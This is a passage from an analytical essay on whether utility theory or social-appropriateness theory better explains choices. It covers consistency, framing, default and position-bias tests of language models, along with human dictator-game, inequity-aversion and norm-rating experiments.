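Here Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Buchanan and Foster proved that a random utility model can reproduce any positive probabilities within one prompt. This formula is more restrictive, because an outcome must keep the same average utility in every comparison. The outcome with the higher average should win more than half the time, so the formula rules out cycles in which x usually beats y, y usually beats z and z usually beats x.

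In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of the sampled trios of outcomes formed a cycle. Coin flips would produce cycles in 25 percent of trios, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles, so the test can rule out random answers. But ranking the 500 descriptions by length would also produce no cycles. The result shows that the models' answers come close to a single ranking, but not that the ranking reflects anything a model values. An appropriateness theorist could say that the models ranked the outcomes by what a good assistant ought to prefer.

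Mazeika and colleagues also found that the fitted utilities matched the answers of larger models more accurately than those of smaller models. They call this measure "test accuracy", which usually means accuracy on comparisons left out of the fitting. They do not describe how they held out comparisons when reporting this result, but they do report holding out 20 percent of 12,746 questions in a separate experiment on retraining a model's preferences.

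The difference matters because the utility model has 1,000 adjustable numbers, a mean and a variance for each outcome, and some of them could fit noise in the answers used to set them. The choice of test comparisons also matters, because it is easier to predict whether an agent prefers a kayak to an asteroid strike than whether it prefers a kayak to a horse.

A different experiment by Mazeika and colleagues avoids most of this difficulty by asking models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a particular museum. The researchers compared the answers with the utilities they had estimated from paired choices. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time. The utilities could have failed to predict these answers, and did fail in a sizable minority of cases.

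Andrews considers it contested how coherent larger models' preferences are. He cites later stress tests by Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar that still found substantial incoherence. He also warns that an agent can satisfy every axiom while maximizing something terrible; a model that consistently preferred more suffering to less would pass the consistency tests.

### One role at a time

Assigning a role to a language model may make its choices less consistent, or it may only change its preferences. *Economic Rationality under Specialization* (Wen, 2025) reports a large loss of consistency. Wen gave OpenAI's o1-mini the same kind of budget task 100 times under each of several instructions. The average efficiency index was 0.916 for a basic agent, 0.298 for an agent told to act as an economist and 0.127 for one told to act as a biotechnology expert.

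The roles may not have caused all of this. Wen also counts 99 GARP violations for the basic agent, 100 for the economist and 88 for the biotechnology expert, so by that count the basic agent was hardly more consistent than the specialists. A second version of the basic agent scored 0.850, so the results also varied without a specialist role. Wen says Chen and colleagues found an index of 0.873 for GPT, but they reported at least 0.997 in every domain of their main experiment. An average of 0.127 is also extremely low. It would require either very unequal prices and an agent that spent heavily on the more expensive good, or mistakes in recording the agent's answers.

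Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, found no such effect in four other models. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with 25 budgets in each of 100 simulations per condition. When the models had no persona, their average index ranged from 0.953 to 1.000 for risk and from 0.968 to 0.999 for choices between self and other. None of the 14 personas, which included occupations, significantly changed any model's index. But personas changed what the models chose in games such as the dictator game. A model given an executive persona might divide money differently from one given a nurse persona, even though both choose consistently.

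This is stronger evidence than Wen's because it covers more models and its baselines are consistent. It doesn't show that o1-mini behaves the same way, and Wen's more detailed instructions about professional priorities might change the result. On present evidence, though, a role is more likely to change a model's preferences than to make them inconsistent.

If roles change tastes, mixing them can ruin a consistency test. Suppose the researcher had told the agent in the two-round example that it ran a charity in round 1 and a company in round 2. It spent 8 of its 10 tokens on the other player as head of the charity and 2 as head of the company. Together these choices violate GARP, but each could be sensible for its role. Andrews therefore advises researchers to assign one role per batch of questions and test consistency within that batch, because it isn't clear that answers given in different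 roles should agree. He still counts inconsistencies between paraphrases of the same problem as failures.

His advice protects the test from false alarms, but a pass then shows only that the model has a utility function within each role, not one across all of them. Dividing the choices among roles also reduces the test's power. About 3 percent of random choosers pass when one role faces each of the two budgets ten times. If the researcher divides the same 20 choices among ten roles, so that each role faces each budget once, about 31 percent pass. With a separate role for every choice, everyone passes, and utility theory rules out no behavior, just as when it could copy whatever the agent did. Andrews avoids this extreme because the researcher assigns the roles before the agent chooses.

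A utility theorist who wants to make a claim about the agent as a whole can predict how its preferences will differ between roles. For example, she could claim that the agent will give the other player's points more weight as the head of a charity than as the head of a company, at every set of prices. A single set of prices at which the agent gave those points more weight as the head of the company would count against her claim.

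Consistency within a role does not favor utility over appropriateness, because many norms also produce consistent choices. An agent that follows the norm "spend equally on both people" will satisfy GARP, and so will one that always buys them equal numbers of points. But a community might admire and expect giving most when giving is most expensive, as the agent in the two-round example did. If a panel had rated such giving most appropriate before the agent played, a norm theorist could have predicted both purchases, which no increasing utility function over the two players' points can explain.

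## Holding preferences fixed across descriptions and games

GARP tells a theorist whether some utility function fits an agent's purchases, but it doesn't stop her from giving the agent a new function when the researcher changes the story or the game. To predict a choice in a story or game that the agent has not yet faced, she has to say which parts of its preferences carry over. Three constraints do this:

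| Constraint | What stays fixed | Behavior it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Description invariance | The choice, under any description of the same options | Cooperating when the prompt mentions friends and defecting when it mentions executives |
| Menu invariance | The ranking of two options, whatever else is available | Cooperating when the only alternative is defecting, then defecting once a third action appears |
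| Parameter invariance | The numbers in the utility function, in every game | Valuing the other player's points at half one's own in a Prisoner's Dilemma, then giving points away as a dictator |

All three must assume that the agent's beliefs stay the same, because a new frame can also change what the agent expects the other player to do.

To apply description invariance, a researcher needs a rule for when two descriptions present the same options. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, give an exact rule for games. Two descriptions are equivalent if their actions can be paired up so that every combination of actions gives each player the same payoff in both. The business and friends prompts meet this condition. But the condition considers only payoffs, so anyone who thinks friendship is itself part of the outcome will reject it.

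Menu invariance lets an agent switch to an option that has just appeared. A diner who orders chicken when the choice is chicken or beef can switch to fish if she learns it is available, but switching to beef would violate menu invariance.

### The last apple

Amartya Sen described a polite guest who breaks menu invariance. She takes an apple when the fruit bowl holds two, but takes nothing when it holds only one, because she doesn't want to take the last apple. If utility depends only on what she eats, her first choice implies that she likes eating an apple at least as much as eating nothing, and her second implies that she likes eating nothing at least as much as eating an apple. Unless she is indifferent, no utility function over these two outcomes fits both choices, even though she isn't confused.

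A utility theorist can explain the guest's choices by redescribing the outcomes. If taking an apple while another remains has a utility of 2, taking nothing has 1 and taking the last apple has 0, the guest maximizes utility both times. This is a reasonable account of good manners. But if she had taken an apple only when it was the last one, the theorist could have explained that too by switching the 2 and the 0. If he may always include the menu in the description of the outcome, no outcome appears on two menus, so no choice can violate menu invariance. His utilities can then fit any choices, as Shah's table of 1s and 0s can.

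The philosopher John Broome proposed in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that a theorist should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who seems to have circular preferences about his vacation. Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He prefers staying home to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay home when he could be climbing.

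Maurice can deny that his preferences are circular by saying that staying home after turning down the Alps is a different outcome from staying home after turning down Rome. Under Broome's rule, this works only if avoiding cowardice is a good reason to prefer one to the other. If it isn't, Maurice has to be indifferent between the two ways of staying home, and his preferences are circular.

Sen's guest passes more easily, because taking the last apple leaves none for anyone else. She would fail if she took apples from blue bowls but refused them from green ones, unless she could give a reason for avoiding green bowls.

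Broome's rule lets the theory rule out some preferences again, but only with judgments about which differences matter, which the axioms of utility theory don't supply. He used this point against philosophers who hold that reason puts no limits on what people may prefer. On their view any difference can justify a preference, so a theorist can always explain away circular preferences by splitting one outcome into two.

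So it matters who makes these judgments. If the agent makes them, any difference it responds to will count. If the theorist makes them after seeing the choices, he can again fit whatever happened. He could ask other people beforehand whether taking the last apple is rude, and split the outcome only if they agree that it is. This would constrain him, but he would then be relying on the same evidence as his rival, which is what a community considers appropriate.

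When the theorist specifies the preference matters as much. Before the guest arrives, he can write down that an item has lower utility if it is the last of its kind and others might want it. He then has to predict that she will also leave the last slice of cake, and that she will take the last apple if her host walks in with a full bag. Either prediction could fail. He needs indirect tests like these for Maurice too, because nobody can offer Maurice a choice between staying home having refused Rome and staying home having refused the Alps.

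### Dictators who can take

Economists found a case like the guest's in the dictator game. In 2007 John List published an experiment in which both players started with $5 and the dictator received another $5. In the basic version, the dictator could give the other player up to $5, and about 71 percent of dictators gave something. In a second version, the dictator could also take up to $1 from the other player, and only about 35 percent gave anything. In a third, the dictator could take all of the other player's $5, and about 10 percent gave.

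The new options only involved taking. If each dictator has a fixed ranking of the possible splits, adding these options can turn a giver into a taker, but not into someone who neither gives nor takes. Most utility functions that economists use also have a single peak, so a person whose favorite split involves giving $2 likes each further step away from it less, and prefers giving nothing to taking $1. She should therefore still give $2 when she can also take. List used different people in each version, so we can only compare shares, but under these assumptions the share of givers should have stayed near 71 percent.

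A theorist can explain the drop the same way he explained the apple. Giving nothing is the meanest thing a dictator can do in the basic version, but in the third version it means not taking $5 from the other player. I think Broome's rule lets the theorist count these as different outcomes, because not taking someone's money is decent and people could reasonably care about that. But the theorist then has to say how much utility a dictator gets from not taking money when he could, and use the same amount in the next experiment.

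Nicholas Bardsley published similar experiments in 2008 and also found that people could switch from giving to taking once the rules allowed it. He considered whether people's evaluations depend on the set of options, as the guest's do. He thought his data better fitted the explanation that people give in dictator games because, when they are only allowed to give, they infer that giving is the point. If so, we learn little from the usual game about how much they care for strangers.

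The results count against inferring from a gift of $2 in one version that a person puts a fixed weight on other people's money in every version. Neither result shows that people are indifferent to others, since a dictator who could take $5 and takes nothing has given up $5 for someone else's benefit.

### Carrying parameters to a new game

Parameter invariance makes stronger predictions than the other two constraints, because a theorist who has measured an agent in one game must use the same numbers in the next. The best-known attempt is the theory of *inequality aversion*, also called inequity aversion, which the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. In its two-player form, someone who receives x while the other player receives y has the utility

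U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

The number α measures how much a player dislikes being behind, and β how much she dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no greater than α.

Two simple choices are enough to estimate α and β. In the first, she is offered s out of £20 in an ultimatum game. Accepting gives her a utility of s − α(20 − 2s), and rejecting gives her 0. If £5 is the lowest offer she accepts, she is roughly indifferent between accepting and rejecting it, so α is about 0.5. In the second, she can either keep £20 and leave the other player with nothing, or have both players get £x. Keeping the £20 gives her a utility of 20 − 20β, and the equal split gives her x. If she switches to the equal split once x reaches 10, β is also about 0.5.

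These numbers apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma in the running example if points matter to her as money does. If she knows that the other player has cooperated, cooperating is worth 3 to her and defecting is worth 5 − 5β, so she should cooperate if her β is above 0.4, as it is here. If she knows that the other player has defected, she should defect whatever her α and β, because cooperating would give her no points and leave her behind the other player.

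The theory also predicts that the share of dictators who give should be the same in all three versions of List's experiment. In the basic version, a dictator who gives g dollars, up to the $2.50 that equalizes the two players, has a utility of 10 − 5β + (2β − 1)g. She gives $2.50 if her β is above 0.5. If it is below 0.5, she gives nothing and takes as much as she can when the rules allow taking. The share who give therefore depends only on how many people have a β above 0.5, and a fall from 71 to 10 percent is too large to reconcile with one fixed distribution of β.

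Much of the argument about Fehr and Schmidt's theory of inequity aversion concerned whether they had fixed their parameters before moving to new games. Shaked (2005) attacked their reasoning in a pamphlet, *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion*. Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, then used the theory as a case study in how the field could raise its standards.

The formulas show why the dispute was possible. In the ultimatum game, a proposer whose β is above 0.5 offers half, so her offer doesn't reveal whether her β is 0.6 or 0.8. Her choice in a public-goods game can. Suppose each token that a player contributes returns 0.3 tokens to every member of the group. If everyone else contributes, holding back one token gains her 0.7 tokens but lowers her utility by β, because it puts her one token ahead of each of the others. With a β of 0.6 she keeps the token, and with a β of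 0.8 she contributes it. A theorist who chooses between 0.6 and 0.8 after seeing the contributions can therefore fit either result while claiming that the number came from ultimatum games.

In their 1999 paper, Fehr and Schmidt committed to the checkable claim that 40 percent of people have a β of 0.6. In a later paper on contracts, written with Alexander Klein, they used a simpler population in which 60 percent were selfish and 40 percent fair-minded. Whether this simplification is harmless depends on the game, because someone with a β of 0.25 behaves selfishly where the threshold is 0.5 but not where it is 0.2.

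Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, replied that the criticism was unsubstantiated. Eckel and Gintis (2009), in *Blaming the Messenger*, called the critique deeply flawed, rejected its view of how theory and experiment relate, and presented a large body of experiments that support inequality aversion as a motive. In a rejoinder, Binmore and Shaked noted that neither reply had challenged their factual claims, and inferred that their opponents conceded them.

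That inference is weak, since people leave claims unanswered for many reasons. But evidence that people dislike inequality doesn't answer the complaint either, because they may well dislike it while their α and β differ from game to game. The motive would then be real, but the values from one game wouldn't predict behavior in the next.

The economists Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann ran the experiment needed to address this dispute. They had the same people play an ultimatum game, a dictator game, a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first, and a public-goods game. They estimated each person's α and β and used them to predict what that person would do in other games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the second player knows what the first did, so her choice can be predicted without knowing her beliefs about the first player's move.

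The theory predicted the behavior of the group fairly well and that of individuals less well. For example, suppose 40 of 100 people have a β high enough that the theory predicts they will return cooperation. If 40 people do return it, the predicted total is correct. But if only 16 of them are among the 40 with a high enough β, the theory has predicted who would cooperate no better than choosing 40 people at random.

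A defender of the model can blame its failed predictions on measurement error. An estimate of β based on one switching point will be rough, so it will predict poorly even if the person's true β never changes. Researchers can test this explanation by measuring each person's β twice, a week apart. If the two measurements agree closely and still fail to predict play in the other games, the problem lies with the assumption that β carries over from one game to another. Until someone does this, inequality aversion with fixed parameters is better supported as a description of populations than of individuals.

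### Defaults, option order and dominated assets

Researchers have tested language models mainly on description and menu invariance. The newest study, *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, October 2026), concerns defaults, which are values that an interface fills in and the user can change. The researchers had seven models play two games once each as one of four group members. In the common-pool game, each member takes between 0 and 30 tokens, and each token is worth less the more the group takes. In the threshold game, each member contributes between 0 and 30 tokens, and the members lose their contributions if the total is below 60.

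The prompt stated a default and told the model that it could choose another number. The default changed no payoff. The researchers read each model's answer probabilities directly and measured the default's *pull*, the increase in the probability of a number when the prompt offers it as the default. If a model picks 18 a tenth of the time without a default and six tenths of the time with a default of 18, the pull is 0.5. They tried four wordings:

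| What the prompt said about the default | Average pull, common pool | Average pull, threshold game |
|---|---|---|
| It is pre-selected and you can change it | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| It is pre-filled and you may keep it or choose another | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| It is shown by default; select whatever you prefer | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| The system suggests it; choose your preferred number | 0.70 | 0.32 |

Some models reversed their choices completely when the wording changed. When the default in the common-pool game was 26, Qwen3.5-9B chose 26 with probability 0.27, 0.90, 0.00 and 0.90 under the four wordings, in the order of the table. There is no obvious strategic reason to take 26, since the group does best when each member takes about 11.5 and the Nash equilibrium is about 18.4.

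A utility theorist would get little help from supposing that the model used the default to predict what the others would do. If the other three members each took 26, a player who wanted only its own payoff would do best by taking 7. The theorist would have to suppose instead that the model expected the others to ignore the default, or that it treated the default as advice.

Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that wording determines the default's pull more than which model is used. I don't think their figures establish this. In the common-pool game, the most and least effective wordings differ by 0.29 on average, but within a single wording, the results for different models and default values have a standard deviation of about 0.4. When the default was 26, GPT-5.1 chose it at least 92 percent of the time under every wording, while Llama 3.3 almost never did. The study does show that a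 result measured with one wording may not hold for another. All seven models answered without reasoning first, so reasoning might also change the result.

Buchanan and Foster tested both description and menu invariance by asking twelve models to choose between investments. Each prompt gave the expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk) of two assets, and the model answered with a single letter. Every model favored an asset with higher return and lower risk than the other. The models rarely preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. When a model's first two choices among three assets implied the third, its third choice agreed 86 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model.

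The same models responded to features that have nothing to do with money. When both options were the same asset, Qwen 3 (14B) gave nearly all its probability to one letter, and most of the others also strongly favored one letter. This is harmless if the assets are identical, but the effect extends to assets that are only similar. Buchanan and Foster swapped the positions of the two assets and counted how often seven of the models picked the same position both times. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one asset was plainly better. It happened in 14 percent of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42 percent of those where the fitted utilities were equal.

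Asking models to explain their reasoning before choosing didn't remove the bias. In Llama 3.1 (8B), the bonus for the first position rose from 0.17 to 2.63 on the logit scale, which is enough to make the model pick the first option about 93% of the time when the choice would otherwise be even.

To test menu invariance, Buchanan and Foster added a third asset that was worse than both of the others. Under the softmax rule with fixed utilities, the odds between the original two should stay the same, but they changed in every model. Gemma 4 was the most sensitive, and its average score corresponds to a shift in the odds by a factor of about 15. A shift of that size turns an even split into 94 to 6, but a strongly favored asset would still have most of the probability.

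The odds can change without the ranking changing, so a theorist could keep the ranking and give up the softmax rule. Other random utility models, with correlated shocks to different options, allow the odds to change. But no random utility model with a fixed distribution of utilities allows an added option to *raise* the probability of an old one. If the agent practically never picks the bad third asset, the probabilities of the original two still sum to nearly 1, so any substantial change from an even split must raise one of them. Buchanan and Foster report odds rather than these probabilities, but it would be easy to check whether either probability rises.

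They also estimated how much each model dislikes risk, using the utility μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation and β now stands for risk aversion. Every model had a positive β, but rewording the prompt changed its size. For Ministral 3, it fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 when they replaced the original sentences with a compact table. That change is large enough to reverse a choice between an asset with a 6 percent expected return and a standard deviation of 15 and one with a 10 percent expected return and a standard deviation of 30. The safer asset has the higher utility under the original wording, but the riskier one does under the table. Gemma 4's β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 in all three wordings they tried, so parameters can stay nearly the same across wordings in some models.

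Developers may be able to train the failures away. Buchanan and Foster retrained Llama 3.1 (8B) toward two chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices on new pairs of assets closely matched the targets. The training also penalized position effects, and the retrained models split their probability almost evenly between identical assets. Whether the trained risk aversion would carry over to insurance or lotteries is unknown.

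### Stories and answer formats

A change in the story around a game is harder to classify than a change of position, because a utility theorist can argue that friendship has value. In July 2026, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues measured the size of the story's effect using Lorè and Heydari's experiment on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2. They did not run any models themselves, but read cooperation rates off the published charts for four games in the business and friends frames and converted them to counts out of 300.

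Their headline result is that cooperation was 0.307 higher in the friends frame, after they cut every difference by 30 percent to test whether the conclusion would survive. Without the cut, the average difference is about 0.44. Their 95 percent interval, from 0.297 to 0.316, reflects only the chance variation in 300 trials per condition and doesn't cover errors in reading the charts. The models date from 2023, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

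The average hides large differences between games:

| GPT-4's cooperation rate | Business | Friends |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Snowdrift (Chicken) | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Prisoner's Delight | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the Prisoner's Delight, cooperating earns more whatever the other player does, so a player would cooperate out of either self-interest or friendship. The frame made no difference in this game. Both a utility theorist and an appropriateness theorist can explain this pattern.

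GPT-3.5's behavior changed less between frames than that of the other two models, but it cooperated only 19 percent of the time in the business version of the Prisoner's Delight, where defecting loses points. An agent can satisfy description invariance by ignoring the game, so a test of invariance needs a second test that changes the payoffs.

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, tested a much wider range of models, 82 in all, and found a large framing effect. In their task, everyone chooses A or B. Anyone who chooses A survives whatever the others do, while anyone who chooses B survives only if enough others choose it too. The share of B answers was 4.3 percent when the prompt opened by saying that choosing A meant survival, and 68.8 percent when it stressed that everyone would survive if a majority chose B. Mistral's models changed the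 most between the two prompts, from 0 to 100 percent B, and DeepSeek's changed the least, from 25 to 35 percent.

The two prompts are not quite logically equivalent, although Wang and Zhang describe them that way. The second doesn't state that people who choose A will survive if A wins, although a reader would normally assume it. It also doesn't specify what happens in an exact tie. Some models may therefore have answered a slightly different question. To check, the researchers could ask each model, after each prompt, who lives and who dies in every case, and then count only the models that gave the same answers both times.

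Answer formats offer a cleaner test because nobody has a reason to care about them. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human surveys, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher comparing a model with one country's people could therefore reach a different conclusion by reversing the answer options.

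Khan and colleagues also revisited a result by Mazeika and colleagues, who had inferred from forced choices that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on the country. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no middle option, it ranked some countries above others. When they added a neutral fifth option, it chose that option in every comparison.

This result is consistent with menu invariance, which permits GPT-4o to switch to a newly added option. An agent with a fixed ranking could like "no preference" best and still lean toward one country when it has to pick. But the result undermines using forced choices to infer how *much* more the agent values one life than another. When the agent has no way to say that it doesn't mind, a faint tendency can lead to the same choice as a strong conviction. Developers may also have trained GPT-4o to give the neutral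 answer whenever one is available, in which case those answers are weak evidence of what it would do with real lives at stake.

### Which utility models a reversal refutes

When an agent chooses differently after a change of wording, the result can refute some utility models and leave others standing. It depends on what the theorist allowed utility to depend on:

| Utility may depend on | A result that would refute the model |
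|---|---|
| The agent's own points | Reliable cooperation in a one-time Prisoner's Dilemma, in any frame |
| Both players' points | A strict preference for different actions in two frames, with the same beliefs |
| Points and a list of features, such as friendship, written down beforehand | Different choices in two frames that match on points, beliefs and every listed feature |
| All of these plus a constant bonus for the option in first place | A bonus that changes from one set of choices to another |
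| Anything | None |

GPT-4's 99 percent cooperation with friends refutes the first model if GPT-4 understood the payoffs. It refutes the second only if GPT-4 expected the same behavior from friends and executives, and nobody recorded what it expected. The third model is consistent with the friends result, but the effects of answer format and asset order count against it unless it had already listed them as things an agent might care about. Broome's rule would exclude both from that list, since no one has a good reason, for example, to prefer an asset because it comes first.

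A utility theorist can treat an option's position as a source of error instead of value. Buchanan and Foster do this when they estimate risk aversion from the open models. They present each pair of assets in both orders and average the results, which cancels any constant bonus for the first position. Combining a stable preference with a stable error is a legitimate model, and it predicts that the bonus should be about the same for every pair of assets.

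For some models, the bonus for the first position stayed about the same across sets of choices. Llama 3.1 (70B) had a bonus of 0.59 on the main set and averaged 0.56 on sets that Buchanan and Foster drew at random. Qwen 3 (8B) had a bonus of 0.30 on the main set but averaged −0.99 on the random sets, where it favored the second position on average, so a constant error doesn't describe that model. A theorist may propose that the error depends on how close the two assets are or how risky they are on average, but should fit the new rule to half of the choices and test whether it predicts the other half.

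## Measuring norms before observing behavior

An appropriateness theorist can measure norms in one setting and apply them in another, much as Fehr and Schmidt tried to do with α and β. She asks one group of people how appropriate each action would be, then uses their ratings to predict what a second group will do. Because the raters never make the choice themselves, she doesn't have to infer the norm from the behavior it is meant to explain.

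Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, turned this idea into a procedure. Economists have adopted and tested it more widely than any rival, according to a review by Charness, Dimant and colleagues (2025), *Experimental methods*. It has four steps:

1. The researcher describes a situation to the raters and lists every action open to the person in it.
2. Each rater marks each action as very socially inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate.
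3. The researcher picks one action at random and pays every rater whose mark for it matches the most common mark in the session.
4. She scores the four marks as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, and averages them to get the action's rating, N.

The payment gives raters a reason to set their own opinions aside, because even someone who sees nothing wrong with keeping all the money earns more by marking what she expects others to mark. This makes the task a *coordination game*, in which players win by choosing the same thing. The raters would earn just as much if they all marked every action "very appropriate", so Krupka and Weber have to assume that a shared sense of what is proper is the most obvious thing to agree on. They left out a neutral mark because raters might have settled on it for reasons unrelated to any norm.

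They then assume that a person values both money and appropriateness:

u(a) = βπ(a) + γN(a)

Here π(a) is the money she gets from action a, β is the weight she puts on each dollar, and γ is her norm weight. The softmax rule turns the utilities of the actions into choice probabilities. Moving from a very inappropriate action (N = −1) to a very appropriate one (N = 1) adds 2γ to her utility, so she would give up 2γ/β dollars to make that move.

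### Giving and taking

Krupka and Weber tested the model on two versions of the dictator game. In the standard version the dictator starts with $10 and can give any of it away. In the "bully" version both players start with $5, and the dictator can give or take up to $5. Both versions offer the same 11 final divisions of the money. Of 199 raters, 107 judged the standard version and 92 the bully version. These are their average ratings for the equal split and for the divisions that favor the dictator:

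| Dictator gets, other gets | Standard | Bully |
|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $9, $1 | −0.64 | −0.83 |
| $8, $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $7, $3 | −0.16 | −0.38 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Two predictions follow for any positive norm weight. The equal split beats every more selfish division by a wider margin in the bully version, so more dictators should choose it there. Keeping everything is only slightly worse than keeping $9 when both involve taking, so a larger proportion of the dictators who don't split equally should keep everything in the bully version.

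A separate group of 106 dictators then played for real money, 52 in the standard version and 54 in the bully version. Excluding nine who gave away more than half, 17 percent of dictators split the money equally in the standard version and 37 percent did in the bully version. Among those who left the other player with less than $5, 40 percent left nothing in the standard version and 52 percent in the bully version.

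The evidence for the first prediction is much stronger than the evidence for the second. The test of the second compares 16 of 40 dictators with 16 of 31, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time, according to a simple test. Krupka and Weber report a p-value of 0.03, but only from a regression that adjusts for the size of the class they recruited from and allows for similarities within sessions.

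The shift in equal splits is hard to explain by fixed preferences over outcomes, because the two versions offer the same outcomes and dictators should have behaved alike in both, apart from chance. A change in beliefs about what the other player will do can't explain the shift either, because the other player makes no move. A pure norm theory, in which people always take the highest-rated action, also does badly. It predicts that everyone would split equally in both versions, and most dictators didn't.

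With β and γ fitted to these choices, the model gets the direction right but underestimates the change. The fitted weights are 0.656 and 1.858. Putting them and the ratings into the softmax rule gives the following shares of all dictators:

| Choice | Predicted, standard to bully | Observed, standard to bully |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 19% to 27% | 15% to 33% |
| Other player gets $1 to $4 | 48% to 40% | 46% to 28% |
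| Other player gets nothing | 23% to 24% | 31% to 30% |

The predicted shifts in the first two rows are less than half as large as the real ones. This may be because the model gives every dictator the same norm weight. A mix of people who care a lot about norms and people who hardly care would more often split the money equally or keep all of it, and less often choose something in between.

### One weight for several experiments

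The model is also a utility function. It resembles the 3-point bonus for doing what friends expect, except that the raters now determine which actions earn the bonus and how the bonuses compare in size. The model's success therefore supports a particular utility function with an independently measured norm term, but it doesn't favor appropriateness over utility as a framework.

The theorist still chooses the norm weight. If she may choose a new one for every experiment, she can explain a rise in generosity by saying that these people cared more about norms. Claiming that γ and β stay the same from one experiment to the next rules out that explanation, so this claim is the part of the theory most open to being proved wrong. Krupka and Weber examined it by collecting ratings for experiments that other researchers had already run.

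In one of these, by Edward Lazear, Ulrike Malmendier and Weber, dictators could leave with $10 instead of playing, in which case the other person got nothing and never learned of the game. Average sharing fell by about half. Leaving produces the same payoffs as playing and keeping everything, but raters gave leaving −0.07 and keeping everything −0.82. Using the weights from the giving-and-taking experiment, that difference is worth about $2.10 to a dictator.

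The second was List's experiment with an option to take $1. Raters found keeping everything more acceptable when dictators could also take (−0.26) than when they could only give (−0.75).

| Experiment | Dictators | β | γ | Price of appropriateness, 2γ/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving or taking | 106 | 0.656 | 1.858 | $5.66 |
| Option to leave | 183 | 0.811 | 2.304 | $5.68 |
| Option to take $1 | 70 | 1.456 | 1.941 | $2.67 |

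Krupka and Weber conclude that the weights are fairly constant, because none of the differences in β or γ between experiments was statistically significant. The first two prices are very close, but the third differs from the first by about 2.7 standard errors if we treat the estimates as independent, which is more than chance usually produces. The test on the weights themselves was too imprecise to show that they are constant. The estimated norm weight was 1.03 lower in List's experiment, with a standard error of 1.04, so the true difference could have been large or zero.

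They point out that List's dictators divided $5 instead of $10. As shares of the sum at stake, the three prices are 57, 57 and 53 percent. Perhaps people will give up a little over half of any sum at stake to act appropriately. This rule was derived from these results, so testing it requires a new experiment. With $20 to divide, the price should be about $11, and a price that stayed near $5.70 would refute the rule.

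Krupka and Weber also ran a harder test, using the weights from their own experiment to predict behavior in the other two without refitting. The predictions matched the main changes in behavior but generally overstated how fairly people behaved in the $5 games. The same approach captured the main features of an experiment by Jason Dana and colleagues, in which many dictators chose not to find out how their decision would affect the other person. In all these cases the researchers already knew how the dictators had behaved. The raters didn't need to know, so nobody tailored the ratings to the choices, but predicting the results of a future experiment would be stronger evidence.

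### What the ratings measure

Raters who are trying to match each other might agree on what people usually do instead of what they should do. The ratings would then be forecasts of behavior, and using them to explain behavior would again be circular. Krupka and Weber answer that the ratings of the equal split would be a very poor forecast. More than 80 percent of raters marked it as very appropriate in each version, but only 15 percent of dictators chose it in the standard version and 33 percent in the bully version.

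They also cite a study of tipping and punctuality in which foreign-born students gave different ratings when they had to match American students than when they had to match people from their home country. A measure of group norms should change when the group changes.

A dictator who has just kept all the money might prefer to believe that keeping it was fine, which could distort the ratings. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) tested for this in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* with 114 students in Maastricht. Thirty-eight had played as dictators, 38 as recipients, and 38 were bystanders who only read about the game. No difference between the groups was statistically significant, but with groups this small, the tests could easily have missed a difference of 0.2, about the size of the gap between giving and taking. Still, the average ratings of dictators and bystanders differed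 by at most 0.10 on each of the 11 actions, so a large bias seems unlikely.

Erkut and colleagues contrast this with a study by Aldo Rustichini and Marie Claire Villeval, who asked players for their own views of fairness before and after playing. Players who had violated their first judgment tended to revise it to suit what they had done. Paying raters to match each other may prevent such revision, because a dictator gains nothing by misreporting what others think.

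Many raters don't understand the task, which is a more worrying problem. Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, repeated the ratings with 751 Americans and compared five ways of asking. About half of those who received the coordination task got a question about it wrong on their first try. The original instructions are confusing because raters are asked what they believe but paid for matching others' answers.

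Raters still judged taking less appropriate than giving under all five methods, and paying them made no significant difference. But the size of the gap depended on the method. For divisions that favored the dictator, raters in the paid coordination task scored taking 0.22 lower than giving, while people who stated what they believed to be socially appropriate (their *first-order beliefs*) scored it 0.43 lower. The coordination task therefore seems to understate differences between situations, perhaps because raters who have to guess each other's guesses rely on the amounts of money instead.

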